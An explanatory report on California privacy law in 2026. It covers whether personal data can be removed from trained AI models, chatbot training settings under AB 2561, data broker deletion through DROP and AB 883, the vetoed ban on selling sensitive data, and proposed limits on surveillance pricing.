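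- **Approximate unlearning.** The developer adjusts the finished weights so that the model performs badly on the data it is meant to forget, while trying to preserve its other abilities.
- **Filtering.** The developer leaves the weights alone and blocks the information when the model is about to produce it.

Approximate unlearning takes much less computation than retraining, but the information may still be in the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested several unlearning methods, then compressed the models by storing their weights with less precision, a routine way to reduce running costs. With methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after compression. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding reversed much of it.

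Deeb and Roger (2024) found a similar problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They used unlearning to remove a set of facts from a model, then retrained it on some of those facts and tested it on the others. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy, even though the retraining facts gave no information about the ones tested. This suggests that most of the facts were still in the weights. These experiments removed groups of facts or texts rather than one person's record, so the percentages would not apply exactly to a deletion request. But the experiments do show that a model's failure to produce a fact is poor evidence that the fact has been removed.

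Preventing a model from outputting personal information might still be legally enough. AB 1008 refers to AI "systems", and a company could argue that a model with a reliable filter is a system that cannot output the information. But the company also stores the weights without the filter, and those remain capable of producing it. The argument is strongest for a chatbot that runs only on the company's own servers, and it fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can run it without the filter.

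Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy whole models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022 a settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without proper parental consent. Both companies had broken the law in collecting or using the data, and the orders did not depend on individual deletion requests. These orders are more useful as precedents for CalPrivacy or the Attorney General than for someone who wants one fact removed from a general-purpose model.

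European regulators use a test that resembles AB 1008's but takes probability into account. In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. The Board also said that national authorities may order a company to erase a dataset or, in some cases, the model itself. CalPrivacy could adopt a similar threshold to define "capable" in California.

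Because personal data is so hard to remove from a trained model, developers get better results by acting before training. They can filter out phone numbers and similar details, remove duplicate documents, and exclude data about people who have objected. CalPrivacy's regulations require a risk assessment for some training uses, but that requirement does not let individuals refuse.

### Privacy settings that stay as users left them

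Many chatbots have a setting that controls whether the company may use a person's chats for training. The CCPA does not require this setting, because its opt-out covers selling and sharing data, not a company's own use of data to improve its models. Companies usually offer the setting voluntarily or to comply with another law.

From January 1, 2027, AB 2561 prohibits an operating system or application from undoing a privacy setting that the user has deliberately chosen unless the user consents, according to Sourcepoint. The bill has exceptions for state or federal law, court orders and subpoenas. A "privacy setting" is any option in an app's privacy menu, or a similarly labeled menu, that lets the user control how the app collects, uses, shares, discloses, keeps or processes personal information.

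The bill responded to software updates that reset people's choices. California Assembly's *AB 2561 (Valencia)* (2026) recounts that when Apple released iOS 17 in 2023, some users noticed that two settings they had turned off were on again. One, "iPhone Analytics", sent Apple information about how people used their devices. The other kept a record of important locations on the phone, where Apple could not see it.

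As introduced, AB 2561 would have gone much further and required every app and operating system to start with its most protective settings, which would have turned training off by default wherever a switch for it existed. A coalition led by TechNet (2026) opposed the bill over its default rule in a March 28 letter. Legislators removed the rule in April to address doubts about whether it was workable, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2561 (Valencia)* (2026). The bill then had no registered opponents.

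The removal matters because many people never open a settings menu. The Consumer Federation of California supported the bill partly because companies were adding AI tools to email, search and social media and enrolling users automatically. The final law does not stop that practice and protects only people who have already made a choice.

AB 2561 does not mention AI training, so the table below is an interpretation of its wording as applied to a chatbot's training switch.

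| What the company does | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Turns training back on in an update after the user turned it off | Prohibited without consent | This undoes the user's choice |
| Turns training on for new users, who never touch the switch | Allowed | The user has made no choice to undo |
| Removes the switch and trains on everyone's chats | Prohibited for users who had turned training off | A company may withdraw a privacy option only if it maintains or increases existing protections |
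| Removes the switch and stops training on chats | Allowed | Users have more protection than before |
| Adds a new AI feature with its own switch, already on | Probably allowed | The old choice may not cover the new feature |
| Treats acceptance of new general terms as permission to train | Does not count as consent | The CCPA requires specific, informed consent and excludes acceptance of broad terms |

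The name of the menu could matter. OpenAI has put ChatGPT's training switch under "Data controls", which seems close enough to a privacy menu because the options there govern personal information. But a company could try to avoid the law by putting the switch under "Product improvement". The April text defined "application" as a software program, mobile app or desktop app that offers privacy settings. A chatbot that runs in a web browser is a software program in the ordinary sense, though the definition did not mention websites.

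AB 2561 may also not cover a change of policy. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not previously trained on ordinary consumer chats by default, began asking users of its Claude chatbot whether to allow it. The permission was already switched on in the notice to existing users. The bill would probably not have applied, because those users had no earlier setting for the company to reverse.

A company might instead leave the switch off and train on the chats anyway. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an audit of web traffic in which 55% of the sites examined set advertising cookies after users had opted out. It is unclear whether ignoring a choice without changing the setting counts as "undoing" it. Existing laws against deceptive business practices fit such a case better.

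AB 2561 is in the Business and Professions Code, not the CCPA, so it covers app developers too small for the CCPA but gives CalPrivacy no power to enforce it. Sourcepoint also found no penalty or enforcement mechanism in the bill. The most likely way to enforce it is through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts act against business practices that violate other laws. Under that law, the Attorney General and local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, and few people will lose either when a chatbot company switches training back on.

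### What data brokers and AI developers must disclose

People cannot easily object to training if they do not know who has their data. SB 361, enacted in 2025, requires data brokers to state in their annual registration whether they sold consumers' data to a developer of generative AI, or shared it with one, in the past year. CalPrivacy has to publish the answer, although the statute keeps some other registration details off the agency's website, such as whether a broker collects names and email addresses (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 361*, 2025).

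Brokers answer only yes or no to whether a generative AI developer received their data. The answer does not name the developer, describe the data, or show whether anyone used it for training. Because a "developer" includes anyone who designs or substantially modifies a generative AI system, a broker that sold a mailing list to a large technology company for advertising might have to answer yes. A broker could also answer no even though a customer later resold its data to an AI developer.

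The registry is still useful because people can act on it. A Californian who sees that brokers are supplying AI developers can send a deletion request through DROP. Registered brokers then generally may not sell new information about that person, either. This cuts off a future supply of training data but does not retrieve what a developer has already bought.

AB 2013, a 2024 law in effect since January 1, 2026, puts a duty on the developers themselves. Anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must publish a summary of the data used to train it. The law applies to systems released or substantially modified since January 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defense systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including:

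- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they contain copyrighted material;
- whether they contain personal information as the CCPA defines it;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it.

These summaries describe datasets as a whole. If a developer truthfully reports that its data includes personal information from the public web, a blogger still learns almost nothing about whether her blog is in it. The law gives her no right to find out or to have the blog removed, and it sets no penalty of its own. The summaries may be more useful to regulators and copyright owners' lawyers, who can compare them with other evidence.

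Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, arguing that the law forces developers to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

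## What changes for data brokers?

From January 1, 2027, data brokers will have to act on Californians' deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45. AB 883 makes this change to the Delete Act of 2023 (SB 362). From July 1, 2027, AB 883 also requires public bodies to tell elected officials and judges that they can use DROP, the state's website for sending deletion requests to brokers.

A business that acted as a data broker in the previous year must register with CalPrivacy. Having a direct relationship with people does not always exempt it. Under CalPrivacy's current regulations, *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, a shoe store that buys data about its own customers and resells it is a broker for that data. The Act exempts data covered by federal credit-reporting and financial privacy laws.

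A 2019 law created the public registry of brokers, but residents still had to write to each company separately, according to the office of the Governor of California (2026). In *Privacy Without Remedy*, Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) audited how 250 brokers handled requests and found that 43% made it impossible for people to exercise all their privacy rights.

### How DROP works

CalPrivacy first verifies that the person lives in California. The person then enters a name, date of birth, ZIP code, email addresses and phone numbers. Optional fields include a phone's advertising ID, a connected TV's ID and a vehicle identification number. The form is free and takes less than 10 minutes, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). People can exclude particular brokers from the request, such as one whose service they use.

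DROP immediately "hashes" each entry, using a formula to turn it into a string of characters. The same entry always produces the same string, but the string reveals the entry only to someone who already has it or guesses it. Brokers download lists of these strings, one for each type of identifier. They may use the lists only to comply with the Delete Act.

To find a match, a broker must put its own records into the same format as DROP's and hash them with the same formula. The regulations give the example of Björn O'Connor-López, whose name becomes "bjornoconnorlopez". A birth date of January 12, 1990 becomes 19900112. For the list that combines name, birth date and ZIP code, the broker hashes each item, joins the results and hashes them again. If the broker has the right name and birth date but an old ZIP code, the final hash won't match. The broker may still find the person by email address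 or phone number.

When a record matches, the broker must delete all the personal information linked to it, including inferences such as a guess about income, and tell its service providers and contractors to do the same. The broker may keep exempt data and anything it collected directly from the person as a customer. Like other businesses, it may delay deleting data from backups. If one identifier matches several people, the broker does not have to delete anything, but it must stop selling or sharing data about any of them.

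Brokers constantly buy new data, so a single deletion would not last long. After deleting someone's data, a broker must use every later cycle to delete any new data it has acquired about them, and it may not sell or share that data in the meantime. A broker that finds no match must keep the list and check newly collected records against it before selling them. A request made in 2026 therefore still applies to a broker that first obtains the person's phone number in 2028.

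### Requests so far

CalPrivacy opened DROP to residents on January 1, 2026, and brokers had to start collecting requests on August 1. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reports that by June 2, more than 300,000 people had signed up and the registry listed more than 580 brokers. By October, the registry listed over 660. On November 24, CalPrivacy put the number of users at more than 600,000, with an average of over 200 deletions each, according to Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026). Only about 1.5% of Californians have used the system.

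Brokers report the deletion figures themselves. In *The Fine Print*, a blog post from a privacy app company, Tobin (2026) points out that a broker enters the code "Record deleted" whether it erased one phone number or a full profile. The total also does not show whether a broker did what it reported. Tobin suggests that CalPrivacy publish the number of requests under each code, including those where brokers found no record or claimed an exemption.

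Starting in 2028, each broker must undergo an independent audit every three years. CalPrivacy began the formal process of writing the audit rules on November 13, 2026, and will hold a hearing on January 6, 2027, according to its *Data Broker Updates and Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Audit Regulations* (2026).

### Fines

A broker that fails to register owes $200 a day. A broker also owes $200 a day for each deletion request it fails to carry out, according to 4As' *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Advances New Regulations at November Meeting*, a summary from an advertising trade group. A broker that ignored 1,000 valid requests for 30 days could therefore owe $6 million. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, compared the penalties to a parking meter that keeps running, in ABC7 News' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting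 Aug. 1*.

So far the fines have been much smaller, because CalPrivacy's cases have mostly concerned registration:

- In January 2026, the agency announced fines of $62,600 for S&P Global and $45,000 for Datamasters, according to Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy’s Latest Data Broker Crackdown* (2026). Datamasters had sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease and agreed to stop selling such lists of Californians.
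- In August, it fined Cybba, a digital marketing company, $52,400. Cybba was the fourteenth broker to receive a penalty for not registering, by the count of Frankfurt Kurnit (2026).
- On September 1, CalPrivacy (2026) announced a $36,400 fine for SalesIntel, which offers more than 200 million professional contacts. That equals 182 days at the daily rate.

The August case against LocateSmarter involved more than late registration. The company had also violated the CCPA by demanding part of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out of sales. Some reports put the penalty at $110,490 and others at $116,490. According to TrustArc's *Data Broker* (2026), the larger figure adds a $6,000 registration fee to the fine.

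CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* shows no penalties through August 27 for ignoring a DROP request, but brokers had only begun processing requests that month. CalPrivacy can also fine a broker $200 a day for incorrect information in the registry, such as a false answer about whether it supplied data to AI developers. It can do so even if the error was an honest mistake, according to its *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026).

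### Which periods become 30 days

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 883* (2026), shortens four periods from 45 days to 30:

- how often a broker must collect requests from DROP;
- how long it has to process a request and delete the data after receiving it;
- how long it has to opt people out of sales when it cannot verify a request;
- how often it must repeat the deletion.

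A resident must still wait 45 days before changing a request. CalPrivacy's regulations still require brokers to download the lists every 45 days, but the statute will override that requirement in January. AB 883 has no transition rule, so a careful broker would download its lists in December and again within 30 days.

A data broker has one period to collect a request and then another of equal length to process it, so the longest wait is twice as long as either. TechInformed describes the old cycle as up to 45 days to download a request and another 45 to process it and report the result. The table adds the new periods in the same way, using the example of a request submitted on June 1, 2027, just after a broker has downloaded its lists.

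| Step | With the old 45-day periods | Under AB 883 |
|---|---|---|
| Last day for the broker to download the request | July 16 | July 1 |
| Last day to delete the data | August 30 | July 31 |
| Longest wait | 90 days | 60 days |

A broker that downloads its lists every week would delete the data much sooner under either rule.

### What officials and judges get

Four public bodies or groups of officials will have to send notices about DROP:

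| Who sends the notice | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Secretary of State | Elected state officials |
| Local filing officers, who receive officials' campaign and financial disclosures and are often city or county clerks | Elected local officials |
| Judicial Council | Superior court judges, appellate justices and Supreme Court justices |
| State Bar | Judges of the State Bar Court, which hears attorney discipline cases |

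They must also notify people who take office later. CalPrivacy will write an explanation of DROP that they can send as the notice. An official then has to submit a request like anyone else, and brokers have the same 30 days to process it.

Technology Law reports that brokers must delete officials' data within 10 days, but the enacted text has no such deadline. The deadline comes from earlier versions of the bill, which would not have required officials to submit requests. The January version required the state to compile lists of officials and judges and gave brokers five days to delete those people's information after CalPrivacy uploaded the lists, according to the California Assembly's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026). The June 3 version allowed 10 days, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026). Two weeks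 later, the Senate replaced the lists with notices and removed the deadline.

Officials do get one legal advantage. If a broker violates the deletion rules for an official's or judge's data, the Attorney General, a county counsel or a city attorney can sue on that person's behalf for actual damages, a court order and attorney's fees. A court can add punitive damages for a willful violation, but only if the official received the required notice, so a clerk's failure to send it could weaken the official's case.

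### Violence against officials and Daniel's Law

In June 2025, a gunman killed Minnesota state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband at home and wounded state senator John Hoffman and his wife. According to court documents described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026), the suspect used people-search services to find addresses. Police found the names of 11 registered data brokers in the suspect's car.

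The committee also cites figures showing that threats are common. More than 40% of state legislators nationwide told the Brennan Center for Justice that they had experienced threats or attacks within three years. The California Highway Patrol received reports of at least 310 threats against judicial officers from 2020 to 2025. These figures don't measure how often brokers' data contributes to the danger, so the Minnesota case is better evidence of that link.

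AB 883's sponsor, Californians for Consumer Privacy, also pointed to New Jersey. In 2020, an attorney with a grudge against federal judge Esther Salas found her address online, went to the house and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. New Jersey responded with Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families demand that a company or person stop disclosing their home address. The recipient has 10 business days to comply, and each violation can cost $1,000.

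Companies have challenged Daniel's Law as a violation of free speech. The Senate privacy committee wrote in June 2026 that these challenges had been "largely unsuccessful", though some were still pending. California's approach is less likely to face such a challenge because it uses an existing deletion system and does not forbid anyone from publishing an address.

AB 883 also protects less, partly because the Delete Act uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, which excludes government records. A broker that copied a judge's address from a property record can argue that it may keep selling the address, while a broker that got it from a store's delivery records would have to delete it. The bill's notices also do not cover officials' families, although a spouse who lives in California can use DROP independently.

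### Objections from brokers

Changing the interval from 45 days to 30 means about 12 downloads a year for brokers instead of eight. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus and other data companies, objected that the original 45 days had matched the CCPA's period for answering requests. CalPrivacy is also raising brokers' annual fee from $6,000 to $9,500 for 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *CalPrivacy Authorizes Rulemaking on Opt-Out Signals, Raises Data Broker Fees* (2026). Companies had already asked the agency to limit enforcement in DROP's first year, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

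The comparison with the CCPA is weak because an ordinary business must verify each person itself, while CalPrivacy checks DROP users' residency and sends their requests in a standard format. Brokers can automate the downloads, and each new list contains only new or changed requests. The main expense is likely to be connecting DROP to the broker's databases, which the broker must do however often it downloads the lists. A small company that processes the lists by hand has a better case because it will have to do so more often.

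Requests can also match the wrong people. If a family shares a phone number, one person's request can stop a broker from selling the whole family's data, even though the others never asked. The broker cannot check with them, because the regulations forbid contacting people to verify DROP requests. But the rule only stops sales instead of deleting a stranger's records, which would be worse, and relatives who want a company to have their data can still give it to the company directly. Missed matches may do more harm, since the person's data stays on sale. People can make a match more likely by adding identifiers to their request, but this requires sharing more personal information.

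The association also opposed letting "a limited class of individuals" sue when CalPrivacy already enforced the Act. The June version would have allowed officials and judges to bring their own suits, but the last amendments, on August 21, allow only public lawyers to sue. This removes the risk of many private lawsuits, though a broker could still face action from both CalPrivacy and a city attorney over the same record.

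The sponsor justified special protection for officials by arguing that threats discourage capable people from public service. That is a good reason to tell officials about DROP, but it less clearly explains why only they should be able to recover damages through a public lawyer. Someone hiding from a stalker may have just as much to fear from a broker that sells their address, but AB 883 gives that person only the shorter deadline.

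## May businesses still sell sensitive data or set prices from personal data?

Yes, businesses may still do both, within limits that mostly depend on the customer taking action. Assembly Member Chris Ward wrote two bills to restrict these practices. AB 1542 would have banned most sales of sensitive personal information, but Newsom vetoed it on September 27. AB 2564 would have stopped retailers from setting individual prices with data gathered by tracking people, but it died on August 31. A company may therefore sell a customer's location history until she tells it to stop, and no California law bans personalized prices as such.

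### What counts as sensitive

The CCPA's list of sensitive personal information, much of which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reproduced in its analysis of AB 1542, covers information that reveals:

- a Social Security, driver's license, state ID or passport number;
- an account log-in or card number, together with the password or code that gives access to the account;
- precise location, meaning a position within a radius of 1,850 feet;
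- race or ethnicity, religion or philosophical beliefs, immigration or citizenship status, and membership in a union;
- the contents of mail, email and text messages, unless the business is the intended recipient;
- genetic data;
- neural data, which comes from measuring activity in the nervous system.

The list also includes biometric data that a business processes to identify someone, and information it collects and analyzes about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. A supermarket receipt for a pregnancy test becomes sensitive when the store analyzes it and concludes that the buyer may be pregnant, if not before.

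Voters approved the list of sensitive data in 2020. Lawmakers added immigration status in 2023, and the California Legislature's *SB-1223 Consumer privacy* (2024) added neural data. CalPrivacy's regulations add the personal information of anyone a business knows to be under 16.

Income, browsing history and past purchases are not on the list of sensitive data, although they can become sensitive if they reveal something on it. A store can learn a lot about what a shopper will pay without using sensitive data, so AB 1542 alone would not have stopped most personalized pricing.

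### The right to limit

Californians can opt out of the sale or sharing of their sensitive data, as with any personal information. They can also use the right to limit, which restricts the company's own use of the data as well.

After a consumer asks a business to limit its use of sensitive data, the business may still use that data to provide what an average customer would expect from the product or service. It may also use the data for security, for brief uses such as showing a non-personalized ad during the current visit, for routine work such as filling orders, and for checking and improving the quality of its products. A weather app could still use someone's location to show a local forecast but could not pass that location to an advertising company.

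A business that uses sensitive data for anything beyond these purposes must tell people about the right and give them a way to use it. It has 15 business days to comply with a request, and must then wait at least 12 months before asking the person to change their mind.

The right to limit does not apply to sensitive data that a business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". For example, a shop that records a driver's license number to prevent fraudulent returns does not have to offer the right for that number. It must still stop selling the number if the customer opts out of sales, because the CCPA treats it as ordinary personal information.

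AB 566, a 2025 law described in EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, will make opting out easier. From January 1, 2027, browsers must let people send every site they visit a signal not to sell or share their data. The signal covers sensitive data too, but a browser setting does not automatically apply to the phone apps that collect much of the location data on the market.

### What AB 1542 would have changed

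As introduced, AB 1542 added only one rule, which barred businesses and their service providers and contractors from selling sensitive data to third parties or sharing it with them, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). Companies could still have collected sensitive data, used it themselves and given it to service providers. People would no longer have needed to opt out to prevent the sale of their sensitive data.

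The final text, reproduced by GovBuddy, had two exceptions. The first let a commercial credit reporting agency sell a person's Social Security number, but only to identify that person's relationship to a business they own. The second referred to clauses in the CCPA's definitions of "sell" and "share", under which a business neither sells nor shares data when a consumer "uses or directs the business to intentionally disclose personal information" or to interact with a third party.

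Summaries of the bill disagree about what consumers could still have chosen. Technology Law mentions only the credit agency exception. The Network Advertising Initiative (2026), an advertising trade group, told Newsom that the ban applied "regardless of the wishes of the consumer". Under the definitions, a disclosure the consumer directed would have remained legal. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1542 (Ward)* (2026), the definitions already applied to the bill, so such a disclosure would have been legal even without a cross-reference to them. Ward agreed to add the cross-reference for clarity.

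But directing a disclosure differs from consenting to one. A runner who tells a fitness app to send her heart rate to her cardiologist directs the disclosure. If she taps "accept" on a notice that lets the app sell her heart rate to advertisers, she consents to a sale the company proposed.

A company could argue that tapping to consent also counts as a direction, but the CCPA treats consent as a separate concept and uses the word in the same section that AB 1542 would have amended. If every consent counted as a direction, the ban would have become an opt-in rule, which business groups requested but did not get. So the trade group was probably right that consent would not have been enough, but it overstated the point by saying consumers' wishes would not matter.

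The final text also left a possible gap. The ban would have been in the same section as the rule that exempts data collected or processed without the purpose of inferring characteristics, so a broker could have argued that the ban did not apply if it only resold raw location records and inferred nothing from them. The credit agency exception is evidence against that reading, because the agency would not have needed an exception to sell a number used only for identification if the ban did not cover such data. CalPrivacy could have settled the question by regulation.

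Under the bill, a business would still have had to tell people which sensitive data it collected, why, and how long it would keep the data. It would no longer have had to say whether it sold or shared the data, which the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), or CalPrivacy, described in a May memo as a conforming change. Technology Law also says that the bill removed the requirement to give notice when collecting sensitive data, which overstates the change.

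### Evidence of harm

Supporters' strongest evidence concerned location data. A phone's movements can reveal visits to a clinic, a mosque or a domestic violence shelter. Ward cited reports that federal agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement, had bought such data to watch and detain people, avoiding the legal safeguards that would otherwise apply. AB 1542 would have barred companies from selling a Californian's location history to an agency, but they would still have had to obey court orders for the records.

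The Senate committee also described Gravy Analytics, a location data company whose subsidiary Venntel sold data to the US government. In December 2024, the FTC accused Gravy of continuing to use location data after learning that people had not given informed consent. In January 2025, hackers claimed to have stolen Gravy's customer lists and records of people's precise movements. Every sale of data creates another copy that someone can steal, and the people in those records have usually never heard of the company holding them.

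The evidence on health data was less direct. Reporters at Consumer Reports, the nonprofit product-testing organization that co-sponsored AB 1542, read the privacy policies of companies that make connected exercise machines. One company, Tonal, said it might collect data about pregnancy, and most of the policies let companies share data with advertisers and others. The Mozilla Foundation reviewed 25 car brands in 2023 and found that Nissan claimed the right to sell information about drivers' health diagnoses and sexual activity. Lawyers often write privacy policies broadly, so this claim does not prove that Nissan sold such information or even had it. The Datamasters case is firmer evidence because that broker sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease.

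Consumer Reports also named stalking, identity theft and price discrimination as consequences of these sales. All three are plausible, but they are hard to trace to a particular sale when the victim does not know who bought the data. A ban avoids that problem of proof, though it also stops harmless sales.

### The advertisers' case for consent

The Network Advertising Initiative, which represents nearly 80 advertising technology companies, asked for a veto of AB 1542 in a September 8 letter. It wrote that its members use health data and precise location for advertising only after getting informed consent. On this view, the bill would have overridden that consent, and small app makers would have lost the advertising revenue that keeps their apps free.

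Supporters, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the union SEIU California, answered that consent requests typically don't explain who will receive the data or how they will use it. Many apps don't work unless people agree, and people see so many requests that they stop reading them.

Consent works better for some transfers than for others. A person can sensibly decide whether to send her health records to a named clinic, but she is much less able to judge what will happen to her location history after an app sells it to dozens of companies that can resell it. AB 1542 would have allowed the first kind of transfer as a directed disclosure and banned most of the second. The advertisers' objection is strongest for transfers in between, such as when an app clearly offers a discount in return for selling location data to one named company.

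To show the benefits of health advertising, the trade group cited several experiments. Yom-Tov and colleagues (2018) studied about 794,000 people who had searched online for diet and exercise terms. Of those who saw health ads, 48% later searched for weight-loss information, compared with 32% of those who saw the usual ads. Athey and colleagues (2023) analyzed 819 randomized experiments with COVID-19 vaccine ads on Facebook and Instagram and found that the ads slightly changed people's beliefs.

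These experiments are good evidence that health advertising can work, but they are only weak evidence against AB 1542. The ads ran on a search engine and social networks, which can target ads using data they collect themselves. AB 1542 banned selling sensitive data to third parties or sharing it with them, so campaigns like these could largely have continued.

The same fact supports the trade group's argument about competition. A large platform can collect sensitive data, analyze it and sell advertising without passing the data to anyone else. A small app usually depends on outside companies for that work, so the ban would have restricted it more.

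The trade group asked for a rule requiring businesses to get opt-in consent before processing sensitive data. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups proposed requiring that consent only for selling and sharing the data. The trade group's proposal would have bound the large platforms too, because it covered a company's own use of the data. In that respect it was stricter than AB 1542.

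An opt-in rule would also have brought California closer to other states, because most comprehensive state privacy laws require consent before a company processes sensitive data. The letter says in a footnote that every such law outside California requires consent for health data, but Utah's and Iowa's require only notice and a chance to opt out.

### The veto

AB 1542 passed the Assembly 42–19 on May 27, one vote more than it needed, and the Senate 31–4 on August 28. Newsom vetoed it, calling it a "categorical ban" and "a step too far" in his veto message, according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. In those phrases he objected to the ban's reach, much as the advertisers had, not to its aim of protecting sensitive data.

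In 2024 Newsom vetoed AB 1949, a large change to the CCPA that would have prohibited businesses from selling, sharing, disclosing or using the personal information of anyone under 18 without consent from the minor or, for younger children, a parent. The Office of the Governor's *AB 1949 Veto Message* (2024) objected to changing the structure of the CCPA. Because AB 1949 relied on consent, an opt-in version of AB 1542 would not necessarily have won Newsom's signature.

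In Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*, the organization's Matt Schwartz called the veto "a gift to data brokers, scammers, and spammy marketers." The opt-out and the right to limit remain in force, as does the CCPA's rule that a business may use data only in ways compatible with its disclosed purposes. The trade group cited that rule as a reason the ban was unnecessary.

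The compatibility rule has some effect. In 2025 the Attorney General reached a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline, which had sent advertisers the titles of articles people read, including some that suggested the reader already had a serious illness. The Attorney General argued that readers would not expect this. But to bring such a case, an investigator must examine what the company disclosed and what its users expected, while a ban would have required proof only that the company sold the data.

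### Other states' bans

Maryland's privacy law was the closest model for AB 1542. It bans the sale of sensitive data and limits collection to what is strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested. AB 1542 had no comparable limit on collection. Oregon's ban covers fewer kinds of data.

| Law or bill | Sale of sensitive data | Can consent make the sale legal? |
|---|---|---|
| California now | Allowed unless the person opts out or limits its use | Adults do not have to consent first |
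| AB 1542 (vetoed) | Banned, as was sharing for advertising | No, but the person could direct a disclosure |
| Maryland | Banned | No |
| Oregon | Banned for precise location, and for any personal data of people under 16 | No |

Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia all passed laws in 2026 that ban or heavily restrict sales of certain sensitive information, according to Consumer Reports. The organization has also published a model bill for other states that covers only precise location data.

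These laws weaken the claim that a ban is unworkable, since a national company must already find and separate sensitive data to comply in Maryland. It is too early to tell whether free apps will lose as much revenue as the advertisers predict, because Maryland's law has applied to companies' data processing only since April 2026.

### What AB 2564 would have banned

Surveillance pricing means using data about a person to decide what price to show them, so two people can see different prices for the same item at the same moment. Airlines and hotels have long raised prices when demand is high, but those increases apply to everyone.

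The version of AB 2564 that the Senate committee described in June defined surveillance pricing as customizing the price of a good for a particular shopper or group of shoppers, based at least partly on personally identifiable information collected with electronic surveillance technology. The definition applied whether the seller gathered the information or bought it.

Gizmodo reports that Senator Catherine Blakespear gave the example of a new father who searches late at night for a baby thermometer. The rule would have barred a store from charging him more because it guessed from his searches that he was desperate, but not from raising thermometer prices for everyone during flu season. The definition covered only goods, so the rule would not have applied to a hotel room, a ride or an insurance policy.

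The bill exempted discounts, including loyalty programs, if the seller met certain conditions, such as being transparent about the basis for the discount. A supermarket could have offered members a lower price on terms it explained to them, but a secret coupon for shoppers whom an algorithm judged likely to shop elsewhere would have been harder to justify.

Other governments have chosen narrower rules. In April 2026 Maryland became the first state to ban surveillance pricing, but only in grocery stores, and activists complained of enormous loopholes. Seattle's city council voted in September to ban the practice in grocery sales. New York requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used personal data to set a price, but still lets them charge that price.

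### How common is surveillance pricing?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many retailers use personal data to set prices. In 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that sell pricing software or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to hand over information. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that companies in the study had at least 250 clients, ranging from grocery stores to clothing retailers, and that the tools could use details such as a shopper's location and browsing history. The staff relied partly on hypothetical examples and did not count how many clients charged individuals different prices. The FTC under President Trump ended the study soon afterwards.

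Outside researchers can compare the prices that different people see. Hannak and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, asked 300 people to search 16 shopping and travel sites while automated browsers ran the same searches. They found that nine of the sites personalized prices or the order of products. The study is old, and reordering products does not change their prices.

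In September 2025, the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and its partners ran a larger test of the grocery delivery service Instacart. They had 437 volunteers in four cities add identical items from the same stores to their carts at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and an item's highest price was up to 23% above its lowest. Instacart said it assigned the prices at random and did not use personal data. It ended its price tests that December.

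If Instacart's account is right, AB 2564 would not have applied, because random prices are not based on personal information. The case also shows that such a law would be hard to enforce. Shoppers can discover that their prices differ, but an investigator would probably need the company's records to find out why.

Public concern about surveillance pricing is better documented than its use. In a poll reported by Gizmodo, 68% of Americans worried that it was adding to grocery costs, and only 5% believed that companies used it to lower costs. The United Food and Commercial Workers union, which opposes the practice, distributed the poll.

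### Discounts and higher prices

The California Retailers Association called AB 2564 "overly broad" and said it threatened individualized discounts and rewards programs. It agreed that the state should stop companies from using personal data to charge people unfairly high prices. Senator Blakespear replied that stores had offered sales and coupons without surveillance for most of modern history, and argued that the bill would have stopped prices that companies "inflated and then artificially discounted".

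Banning higher prices while allowing discounts is difficult because both can produce the same result. If a store sets a price of $20 and sends half its customers a $5 coupon, those customers pay $15 and the others pay $20. Everyone pays the same amount if the store instead sets a price of $15 and charges the other half $5 more. A law that banned only the second method would encourage stores to raise their list prices and use the first. This is a good reason to attach conditions to a discount exemption, even though the conditions make ordinary promotions harder to run.

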